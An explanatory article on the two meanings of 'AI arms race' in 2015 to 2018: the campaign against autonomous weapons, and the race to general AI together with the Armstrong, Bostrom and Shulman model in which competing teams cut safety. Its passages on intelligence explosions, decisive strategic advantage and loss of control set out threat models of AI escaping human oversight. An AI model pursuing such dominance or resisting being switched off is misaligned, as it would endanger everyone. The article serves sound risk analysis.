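# The autonomous weapons arms race and the race to general AI in public debate, 2015 to 2018

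## Which two races were people talking about?

Between 2015 and 2018, scientists, journalists and politicians used the phrase "AI arms race" for two different dangers. One was a military competition in autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. The other was a competition to build the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. People feared that developers in this race would skimp on safety to finish first.

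Both uses of "AI arms race" appeared in the same week. On 28 July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signatories wrote that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea" and asked for a ban. On 1 August the journal *AI & Society* put online *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), first issued as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The paper also describes its subject as "an AI arms race", but its racers are teams of developers, each trying to build the first AI, and it contains no armies or weapons.

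The word "military" could have distinguished the two races, but the letter's signatories used it inconsistently. They wrote "military AI arms race" twice, but elsewhere just "a global AI arms race", which could equally describe the race Armstrong and colleagues had in mind.

### The terms

The AI of the 2010s was narrow AI, which people build for one kind of task, such as recognising faces or driving a car. General AI, or AGI, would cover most of what human minds do. Definitions of AGI differ slightly even within one organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) describes general AI as working "roughly at or above human level", while the institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes it as outperforming people at nearly every cognitive task.

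Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The usual argument for expecting it to follow AGI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Designing AI is an intellectual task, so a machine that does it better than its designers could build a better machine, which could then build a better one. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to care who builds the first AGI, and how carefully, because superintelligence may follow soon after. Armstrong and colleagues use neither term. They write of the first "proper" or "true" AI and assume that it will be very powerful, so by "AI" they mean something far beyond the software that would steer an armed drone.

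The signatories of the July letter defined autonomous weapons as weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Their example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. They excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make all the targeting decisions for these weapons. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives almost the same definition and explains the mechanism. After someone activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

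States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs page *What are LAWS?*. A weapon doesn't need AI to be autonomous. A landmine, once active, goes off without further orders when something trips its trigger, and weapons with simple autonomous functions have existed for decades. The signatories in 2015 worried that AI was about to make such weapons far more discriminating and mobile, which would not require AGI.

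An arms race is a build-up of weapons by rivals, each reacting to the other. A competition in autonomous weapons is literally an arms race, while a competition for AGI is one only by analogy. The similarity is that rivals react to each other, with each team cutting its precautions a little because the others have cut theirs. Armstrong and colleagues say that their model would also suit other technology races in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. The phrase was also used more loosely. In spring 2014, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek attributed self-driving cars and digital assistants like Siri to "an IT arms race" in a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They were describing ordinary commercial competition rather than a race for weapons or AGI.

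### The two races side by side

The table shows how the people worried about each race described it from 2013 to 2015. "Meaningful human control", in the last row, is the standard campaigners want for every use of force. It requires a person to understand the attack and decide whether to carry it out.

| | Autonomous weapons arms race | AGI race |
|---|---|---|
| Who races? | Militaries, starting with any major power that pushes ahead | Companies, research teams or states |
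| For what? | Weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention | The first AGI |
| Over what time? | Years | Probably decades |
| What goes wrong? | The weapons become cheap and common, and reach terrorists, dictators and warlords | Teams skimp on safety to finish first, and the winner's AI causes a disaster |
| Who is harmed? | People in war zones, and people whom a government or armed group wants to kill or subdue | Potentially everyone, the winner included |
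| What remedy? | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Trust between teams, shared discoveries, joint projects, fewer teams |

The timescales are guesses from 2015. The signatories wrote that deploying the weapons was feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. For AGI, the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks* page cites a poll of the AI researchers at a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. The median guess for when human-level AI would become at least as likely as not was 2045, but some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. Because they disagreed so much, "decades" is a weak summary of their opinions.

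The two races differ most in the row on what goes wrong. Much of the danger from an autonomous weapon comes from its working properly, because it kills the people its owner wants dead and the owner may be a warlord. The danger from AGI, as Armstrong and colleagues treat it, comes from a machine that fails to do what its builders wanted because they hurried. Hawking and his co-authors had drawn the same distinction, writing that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They gave autonomous weapons as their near-term example and superhuman AI as the distant one.

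Loss of control was the central worry in the AGI race, but it was also a secondary worry in the weapons race. In *Benefits & Risks*, the Future of Life Institute warns that militaries would make autonomous weapons very hard to switch off, so that an enemy could not disable them, and that people could then lose control of them. It adds that this risk exists with narrow AI and grows as AI becomes more capable.

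The remedies for the two races depend on different people. Only governments can ban a weapon. Developers could merge two AI projects or share a discovery on their own, although Armstrong and colleagues also mention building trust between nations.

### Two institutions and a chronology

Much of this history involves one treaty and one non-profit. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states, bans or restricts particular weapons through protocols, and members can add new protocols, as UNODA explains. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Because they decide by consensus, the United States, Russia and other military powers could prevent negotiations on a binding treaty in November 2026, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

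The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, tries to steer powerful technologies towards benefit and away from extreme large-scale risks. Its co-founder Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* that FLI helped to organise the July 2015 letter. FLI also convened the conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, where researchers discussed AI at and beyond the human level.

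These are the main events of the period. The dates of the CCW talks follow Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

- 23 April 2013: Human Rights Watch (2013) announces the launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons.
- October 2013: Armstrong and colleagues issue their model of a race between AI teams.
- Late 2013: CCW members agree to hold informal expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons.
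- Spring 2014: Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek publish their newspaper article on the risks of AI.
- 2014: CCW members hold the first of three yearly expert meetings.
- 2–4 January 2015: FLI holds its Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI.
- 11 January 2015: AI researchers publish an open letter calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI.
- 28 July 2015: Russell and Walsh announce the open letter on autonomous weapons.
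- 1 August 2015: the paper by Armstrong and colleagues appears online in *AI & Society*.
- December 2016: CCW members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons.
- January 2017: FLI holds its Asilomar conference, which produces 23 principles for AI, with separate ones for each race.
- 20 August 2017: FLI publishes news of a letter in which founders of nearly 100 AI and robotics companies urge the UN to act on autonomous weapons.
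- 13–17 November 2017: the Group of Governmental Experts meets for the first time.
- 18 July 2018: Common Dreams (2018) reports a new pledge against lethal autonomous weapons by AI researchers and companies.
- 27–31 August 2018: the Group of Governmental Experts holds its second session of the year, having drawn up possible guiding principles.

The formal announcement was on 28 July, but the text was already public. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) covered it in *Fortune* on the afternoon of the 27th. Members of the expert group had planned to start their first meeting on 21 August 2017 but postponed it because a few states had not paid their fees, as Conn (2017) explained in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*.

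### The people in both debates

Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was near the centre of both debates. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) credits its founders and Russell in particular with the letter of January 2015, which covered both narrow and general AI. Six months later he announced the letter on autonomous weapons. According to the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he sat on a panel about superintelligence at Asilomar. In August 2017 he supported the company founders' letter, warning of "vast swarms of lethal microdrones".

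Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was less prominent in public but did much to bring these people together. Tallinn co-founded FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which studies threats to human survival, and paid for the Puerto Rico conference, according to CRASSH, a Cambridge humanities centre. Tallinn signed the weapons letter in 2015, then joined the superintelligence panel, and signed the pledge in 2018.

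The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, advised both organisations. Both men signed the January letter (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015) and the July one. Musk also gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, a donation announced on 15 January 2015. Stop Killer Robots, the campaign against autonomous weapons, reported the donation on its website, so the campaigners were following at least some of the other debate.

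Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Musk both signed the two 2015 letters, the founders' letter of 2017 and the pledge of 2018. Neither was building autonomous weapons, so in that debate they were outsiders asking governments to hold back. In the race to general AI, unlike Hawking, they were among the people who would have to hold back, because DeepMind was trying to build it and so was OpenAI, which Musk helped to found in December 2015.

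Because of this overlap, readers kept meeting the same few names, and often the same organisation, whichever danger was in the news. FLI's *AI FAQ*, from October 2015, gives an idea of how that looked from outside. Its first question is about who wrote "FLI's open letter", meaning the one from January. Two questions later, the subject is FLI's open letter on autonomous weapons, and after that the answers move on to human-level AI. The overlap is not evidence that any of these people confused the two dangers. Hawking and Russell had separated them clearly in 2014, before either letter existed.

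## What arms race did the 2015 open letter warn of?

The signatories of the July 2015 letter predicted that a military arms race would eventually make cheap autonomous weapons available to almost anyone who wanted them. Their argument involves neither AGI nor the fear that people will lose control of machines.

### Where the letter came from

The letter was Stuart Russell's idea, according to NPR (2015). Russell (2022) traced it to a disappointing trip to Geneva earlier that year, when he spoke to CCW members as an AI expert. He doubted that morality alone would sway governments that distrust each other's morals, so he appealed to their self-interest. He told them that AI would make killing so cheap that even the strongest states would be less safe. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspected that they wanted to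 stay ahead of any enemy who might build such weapons. He and his allies decided that presentations would not be enough.

In May 2015 Russell put the case to scientists in a comment in *Nature*, "Take a stand on AI weapons". Two of the letter's best-known phrases come from this comment, which said that deployment was feasible "within years, not decades" and that autonomous weapons would be the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. The comment also gives technical detail that the letter lacks. It describes two programmes of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. One was meant to let tiny rotorcraft fly fast and unaided inside buildings, and the other to let teams of aircraft carry out a whole strike while the enemy jammed their link to a human commander. Russell expected physical limits on range, speed and payload to constrain such weapons more than any weakness in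 their AI. He also wanted the professional societies of AI and robotics to take a position, and was still working towards that seven years later.

The number of signatures grew over time. Communications of the ACM (2015) counted more than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers on 27 July 2015. By the end of that week the letter had nearly 14,000 signatures in total, according to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. An early, undated copy of the letter, Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, lists 15,178 names, including 2,274 researchers, and a later copy from Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171, including 2,981 researchers. The Future of Life Institute (2017) counted over 3,100 researchers in August 2017. Russell gives figures of 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others for spring 2022. By May 2026 the letter's own page at the Future of Life Institute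 showed 34,378 signatures. Researchers make up about 15 per cent of the total in the counts that list them separately, so most signatories came from outside the field. According to Russell, the researchers included almost the entire leadership of AI.

### The argument, step by step

The letter is four paragraphs long. Laid out as premises, its argument runs roughly like this:

1. Armed forces could deploy autonomous weapons within years.
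2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. The weapons need no costly or rare materials, so all significant military powers will mass-produce them cheaply.
4. They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.
5. Such buyers will find them ideal for assassinations, for subduing populations and for killing a particular ethnic group.
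6. Treaties have successfully prohibited other weapons, with the support of the scientists concerned.
7. So governments should ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

The signatories acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the owner's casualties but could also make going to war easier. They set aside that familiar dispute and wrote that the "key question" was whether to start a global arms race or prevent one. They also feared that AI weapons would tarnish their field and set the public against it.

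People disagreed about the first premise at the time. Russell recalls that the campaigners, including 20 winners of the Nobel Peace Prize, expected the weapons in 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. His own reasoning went part by part. A weapon needs something that moves, and quadcopters were on sale. It needs to perceive its surroundings, and the software in self-driving cars could already track people and vehicles. It needs to make tactical decisions, which programs did in video games, and it needs to carry something lethal, as remotely piloted drones did. Russell even thought a weapon easier to build than a self-driving car, because a car cannot make mistakes, whereas an army can live with a weapon that works 80 per cent of the time and send three. (If the three fail independently of each other, at least one works in 99 cases out of 100.)

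In November 2017 the Russian ambassador told Russell that such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell's counterexample is the Kargu, a Turkish drone. He reads a 2021 UN report as saying that Kargus hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without a person directing them. If he is right, the open letter's forecast of "years, not decades" was a good one.

The warning depends heavily on the second premise, and the signatories gave no argument for it. Some evidence suggests they were right about the motive. Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, quotes Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who wanted "our competitors to wonder what's behind the black curtain" and spoke of keeping a military edge over China and Russia. That uncertainty gives competitors a reason to build something too. In the same article, Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University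 of Washington, pointed out that neither side need feel responsible, because each can say that it is only making its weapons more accurate and that there would be no race if the other side relaxed.

In the third premise, the signatories contrasted autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons, which require materials that are hard to get. Russell later explained that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person at close range with three grams of explosive, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. Because autonomous drones need no operators, one person could launch a million of them, while a million remotely piloted drones would need a very large number of pilots. Russell calls them scalable weapons of mass destruction for this reason, and notes that a conflict could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold.

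The sixth premise cites as precedents the bans on chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons, and on nuclear weapons in space. The ban on biological weapons is the strongest precedent, because the argument that persuaded governments was so similar to the letter's. In 1966 American biologists and chemists wrote to President Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would be a cheap means of mass killing. His successor, Nixon, became convinced that they would make the United States less safe and renounced them unilaterally in 1969. Britain then helped to start negotiations on a treaty. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it, so "successfully prohibited" is too generous. Toby Walsh was more careful in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* (The Conversation, 14 August 2015). He granted that states had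 breached some bans and that not all states had ratified others, but argued that stigma had still limited the use of the weapons.

### What the ban would cover

The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive" weapons only, which leaves room for defensive ones such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles autonomously. Russell exempts anti-missile systems because, although autonomous, they do not kill anyone. These two tests can lead to different conclusions about the sentry robots in the Korean demilitarised zone, which Walsh and Russell both cited. The robots have an automatic mode in which they can shoot a person kilometres away without human approval. They are lethal, but their owner would surely call them defensive because they guard a border.

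Walsh told Communications of the ACM that the signatories deliberately left open how much autonomy is too much, because diplomats would need room to bargain at the end of any negotiation. He admitted that "fire and forget" missiles already sound a lot like autonomy. Signing the letter did not commit anyone to refuse military work. Russell said it could be morally consistent to argue for a treaty against AI weapons while developing them, for instance to defend one's country against a larger enemy's AI attack.

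### Rivalry and spread

The letter contains two warnings, one about rivalry between military powers and the other about weapons spreading to people outside those powers. Walsh listed "There will be an arms race" and "Killer robots will proliferate" as separate items among five concerns in an article for CNN that autumn, which Conn (2015) summarised in *From CNN*.

Some people accepted only one of them. Mark Gubrud, who taught peace and war studies at the University of North Carolina and signed the letter, dismissed the threat from small groups as a James Bond fantasy. He told Communications of the ACM that autonomy would strengthen a force only modestly and would not let North Korea defeat the United States. He feared a new Cold War between great powers armed with these weapons. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, he said the threat is war itself. By contrast, The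 Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* treats the letter mainly as a warning about proliferation.

So rivalry between major powers would be dangerous even if autonomous weapons did not spread, but it may not be needed for them to spread. The signatories argue that competition between major powers leads to mass production, which then supplies the black market. Yet Walsh wrote two weeks later that the technology for swarms of armed quadcopters was "practically on the shelves of hardware stores". If that is true, a terrorist group can buy commercial drones and adapt them without waiting for the United States and China to race. A state doesn't need a great-power rival to start producing and exporting weapons either. Russell's main example of an autonomous weapon in use, the Kargu, came from a government-affiliated firm in Turkey.

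The worst case for the spread of these weapons, though, depends on something like a race. A group that adapts hobby drones may end up with dozens. Russell's million weapons in a container require factories, reliable designs and a large, steady buyer, and the most obvious buyers are armed forces competing with each other. Rivalry therefore affects the number and quality of the weapons that spread more than whether they spread.

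A treaty could deal with one danger and leave the other. Late in 2019 Tegmark convened a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, including Russell, and they considered banning only weapons below a minimum weight and explosive payload. There was a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Such a ban would cover the cheap swarms that a warlord might buy, but the major powers could go on competing in autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought it better than nothing but far from ideal, since everyone would in effect have accepted that machines may decide whom to kill.

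### "Stupid AI"

None of the seven steps requires a machine that thinks like a person. Russell explains a weapon's autonomy by comparing it to a chess program's. People write the program and press "start", but they do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. An autonomous weapon chooses targets in the same sense, by calculating from its camera images, with "no evil intent, no self-awareness". The letter's weapons are "beyond meaningful human control" only in the sense that people do not choose their targets.

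Walsh went further and said that the lack of intelligence was itself a danger. In January 2017 he told Conn (2017), in *Toby Walsh Interview*, that "it's actually stupid AI that they're going to be fielding", meaning weapons that cannot tell combatants from civilians or follow the laws of war. He repeated the point that August in IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*: "In the short term, I worry more about stupid AI than smart AI." His longer-term worry was also about weapons, namely industrialised war with machines that people could not defend themselves against. He had little patience with the idea of an AI that improves itself, and said in Berlin Policy Journal's *We're Building Technologies That Are, by Their Very Nature, Dual Use* that people were "too alarmed" about it. But he thought researchers might one day make machines much more intelligent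 than people through ordinary hard work.

The "stupid AI" worry is in tension with the letter. The worry is about weapons that select targets badly because they cannot tell a soldier from a child, whereas the letter warns of weapons that can select well enough to kill the members of a single ethnic group. Russell firmly sided with the letter's concern. He now considers the campaign's early focus on accidental targeting, such as a robot shooting children who are playing with toy guns, "a strategic mistake", because it invites the answer that better software will solve the problem. Walsh's two worries are compatible if crude weapons come first and capable ones later, but an engineer who fixed the first problem by improving targeting could make the second worse.

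At least one signatory, George Dvorsky, read the letter as a warning about superhuman machines. In his Gizmodo article, he imagined AI systems of "greater-than-human intelligence" trying to outwit each other while people watched from the sidelines. He wrote that this was exactly the kind of AI arms race that he and the other signatories wanted to avoid. Only the words "AI arms race" and "human control" in the letter support that reading, so even a signatory could easily confuse the autonomous weapons race with the race to general AI.

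### Would robots fight better than soldiers?

The best-known objection came within a day. Ackerman (2015), an editor at the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, argued that nobody could prevent armed autonomous robots from existing, so the question was whether they could fight with fewer casualties than people. Gizmodo and Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* quoted him at length. He expected robots to become as good as soldiers at identifying enemies, because the rules of engagement depend on things sensors can detect, such as whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it at you or has fired it. Comparing the robots to self-driving cars, he argued that you should let a car drive even if it is only 5 per cent more likely to keep you safe than your own driving, and that if armed robots could save lives, perhaps we are obliged to develop them.

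Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who had worked on the question for almost ten years, gave a more careful version in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the situation is unclear, which is hard for a frightened soldier. It does not seek revenge, and it could report crimes by the people fighting beside it. But Arkin did not think such robots were close, and he was not opposed to a ban in principle. He wanted research to continue and thought campaigners would do better to ask for a moratorium.

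Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied to Ackerman in the same magazine in early August 2015. Their main objection was that his comparison assumes robots would fight in the same places, numbers and circumstances as soldiers do now. Russell later told American and British diplomats that civilian deaths could rise even if each weapon is more accurate than a soldier, because different parties may use the weapons more often and against different targets. This objection seems to deserve more weight than Ackerman gave it, because the letter is about who will have the weapons. A warlord who wants to kill civilians gains nothing from software that spares them, and, as Walsh said in 2018, other parties "will be quite happy to take those ethical safeguards off".

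Walsh had already made a simpler counterargument before Ackerman wrote. If software identifies targets better than people do, soldiers can use it and still make the final decision. Walsh's example was the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988. Better identification might have prevented that without letting the ship's computer fire on its own. Ackerman's argument justifies putting more AI in weapons, but removing the person from the decision requires a further argument, perhaps about speed or jammed communications.

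### Could a ban work?

Ackerman's other objection is harder to answer. Drones that fly further, carry more and need less supervision have too much commercial value to give up, and armies want the same qualities. "We're not going to stop that research," he wrote, "because everybody wants delivery drones". The signatories themselves feared the weapons because they would be cheap and easy to make, which would also make them hard to ban.

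Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign, called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*. By Walsh's summary, Galliott argued that UN bans are virtually useless, that weapons of this kind already exist, and that the real worry is sentient robots. Walsh answered that the call for a ban was "independent of whether robots ever gain sentience". He also argued that weapons can be banned after they exist. Armies had anti-personnel mines long before the treaty against them, and states have since destroyed 46 million. China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before the 1998 ban, and nobody was using them in Syria.

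Walsh conceded that software that tracks pedestrians so a car can avoid them could guide a drone towards them with a change of "one line of code", but he answered that governments had banned chemical weapons without banning chemistry. The analogy only partly holds, because chemical weapons leave a substance that inspectors can find, whereas an autonomous drone and a remotely piloted one may differ only in their software. A ban could still deter arms companies from selling the weapons openly and armies from buying them in bulk, which would address the mass production in step 3. It would do much less to stop the group with a few dozen adapted drones.

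### Had the race already begun?

In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Geist (2016) agreed that the race was dangerous but rejected the letter's proposed ban. He argued that AI research had been tied to defence for so long that a military AI race was already well under way. He also thought the signatories had defined the problem too narrowly, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not select or engage targets at all. To manage the race, he proposed that AI researchers develop a security culture, monitor new weapons technology and talk informally with their counterparts in other countries ("Track II" diplomacy), which could help prepare for later arms control agreements.

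In 2015 Walsh and the other signatories had written of preventing a race "from starting", but in January 2017 he conceded to Conn that an arms race was happening among militaries "already, today". This weakens his argument only a little, since his examples of mines and lasers show that a weapon can be banned after it exists. But a treaty would have to persuade states to give something up, which is harder than persuading them not to begin.

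The defence analyst Paul Scharre disagrees that there was an arms race. In an undated interview with Rodriguez, he notes that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget and describes a competition over who can put the technology to use. But he supports Geist's point about scope, for which the signatories had no ready answer. One of his deepest concerns is automation in the command and control of nuclear weapons, which a ban on weapons that select their own targets might not cover.

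### The founders' letter of 2017

Walsh also organised the company founders' letter of August 2017, which 116 people from 26 countries signed. He told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns, and to help move the UN talks forward, which had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars". In the letter, titled *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, the founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others might repurpose their technology for weapons.

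The 2017 open letter repeated the 2015 warnings about an arms race, despots and terrorists. It added that weapons could be hacked and used for purposes their owners never intended, and that wars would be fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". Walsh later spoke of "flash wars", in which opposing systems react to each other and start a war that nobody wanted, much as trading programs can cause flash crashes in financial markets. People would lose control of events in such a war because of a feedback loop between fast, simple systems, which would not require AGI.

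The founders asked for less than the researchers had. They urged states to work on "means to prevent an arms race" and to "find a way to protect us all", but never used the word "ban". That word appears in the press release published by the Future of Life Institute (2017), and it spread from there into the headlines. The World Economic Forum's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for a ban on autonomous weapons* (2017) uses the word in its title, although the article describes the letter as "more circumspect".

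Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first founder to sign, had practical doubts about a purely technical ban. Speaking for himself, he told IEEE Spectrum that he had found no feature that makes a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous and that an outsider could easily audit. He suggested building weapons so that investigators could trace each attack to the person who authorised it. This would still leave open what the person had authorised, which could be a single shot or a hunt for targets over several hours.

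## What race to general AI did risk theorists fear?

A separate literature on the race to general AI began before anyone drafted a letter about autonomous weapons. Risk theorists usually compared this race with the race for the atomic bomb.

### From nuclear weapons to the intelligence explosion

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) compared intelligent software with nuclear weapons and looked for ways in which they differ. An "intelligence explosion" is the self-improvement that Good foresaw, happening too fast for people to deliberate or supervise. Several authors wanted governments to slow AI research so that developers could make self-improving programs safe. People who expected an intelligence explosion replied that countries compete and would not hold back together, and some of them cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

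Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out the main differences in an outline for the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. They used the phrase "AI arms race" but wrote that the threat did not seem to be "primarily about the direct application of AI to warfare". Drones had become much more important, but a country slightly behind in drones could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

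Risk theorists thought an intelligence explosion would be different because it would speed up the invention of everything else. A state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project", get sole access to advanced AI for a few months, and move many generations of technology ahead before its rivals started. It might then be able to disarm nuclear powers safely. A lead of a few months is short by historical standards. The first five nuclear powers first tested weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though Soviet spies had infiltrated the American project and Britain had taken part in it.

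Developing AI might also be far more dangerous than developing the bomb was. The Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether a test could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, but their calculations made this look extremely improbable. The project is therefore weak evidence about whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a serious risk of global catastrophe. Leaders might face that choice with AI. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to one state. Shulman and Armstrong gave computing power as an example of the temptation. More of it would make AI systems faster and more numerous, which would speed up progress but leave people unable to supervise them closely.

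The racers in this outline are governments. In a comment below it, a reader asked whether a race between companies also deserved attention. The outline was to be followed by a mathematical model, and Shulman and Armstrong published one with Nick Bostrom in 2013. The racers in that model are just called "teams".

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. If the first superintelligence brings such a lead, only one competitor can win the race, and coming second is worth little.

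Katja Grace (2014) put the idea to an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, and participants used the atomic bomb as a test case. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had its own bombs. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the United States could have done it, a small group within the country would have found it hard.

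Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, quantified that last doubt. He argued that if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and at 10,000 times it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. If a company became economically dominant, he thought it more likely that others would seize its assets by force than that it would get away with seizing theirs. He agreed with Bostrom about very fast jumps in ability, especially if they took most of the world by surprise.

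*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the head of Alibaba announced over $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence, which makes a billion dollars look small. A project of that size would need a much smaller jump, but experts still disagree about what the jump would bring. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) discusses whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. The second possibility is closer to the fear about autonomous weapons in the 2015 letter.

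Bostrom called the resulting pressure to sacrifice safety a "race dynamic", according to the reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 28*. He wanted developers to start collaborating early, while nobody knew who would benefit most, and to adopt a "common good principle" that superintelligence should serve all of humanity.

### The model

Armstrong and colleagues had already turned this reasoning into mathematics. Their race works as follows:

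- There are n teams, each trying to build the first AI.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
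- A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds.

The letter e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Going from no precautions to total safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 10, that point seldom decides the race, because the teams' capabilities are usually more than a point apart. If µ is 0.1, an unskilled team with no precautions beats a highly skilled team that takes even modest ones.

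Armstrong and colleagues call the competition in their model an arms race, although it involves no weapons. The teams cannot attack one another, and only the winner's own product can kill anyone. The race ends when one team finishes, whereas states in a conventional arms race can keep adding weapons as long as they can pay for them.

### Why each team cuts safety

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They calculate it for three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everyone's. In 2013 they thought the first situation was close to the truth, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

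Two ignorant teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, both at total safety, each win half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises by about 0.1/µ, or 5 percentage points. At this level of enmity, turning a loss into a win raises its payoff by a full point, so it gains about 0.05. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.05. The cut gains it nothing, so both teams stay at total safety.

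With five teams, the same cut still gains about 0.05, but the team would have won only a fifth of the time without it, so the loss falls to 0.02. All the teams therefore cut their safety, and winning becomes less attractive as they do, because the winner's AI is less likely to work. They stop at s = 0.4, where a further cut of 0.1 would gain 0.02 and lose 0.02, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

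In general, a team gains se/µ and loses 1/n for each unit of safety it gives up. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). Lower safety hurts a team only in the cases where it would have won anyway, and those cases become rarer as the number of rivals grows.

When each team knows only its own capability, x, weak teams have the most reason to cut safety, because they would seldom win by being careful and so have little to lose. In equilibrium a team's safety is x/k, where k = 1 + e(n − 1), up to a maximum of 1. The strongest team still wins, but it too has cut safety unless its capability is at least k.

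If the teams know one another's capabilities, the outcome depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. Suppose enmity, e, is 1 and Δ is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.8, the second team could win with a safety just under 0.3. That would give it almost a 30 per cent chance of success, which is better than the payoff of zero it gets when the leader succeeds. To remove this temptation, the leader cuts its safety to 0.5, so that the second team could win only with no safety at all. For other levels of enmity, the leader's safety is Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1.

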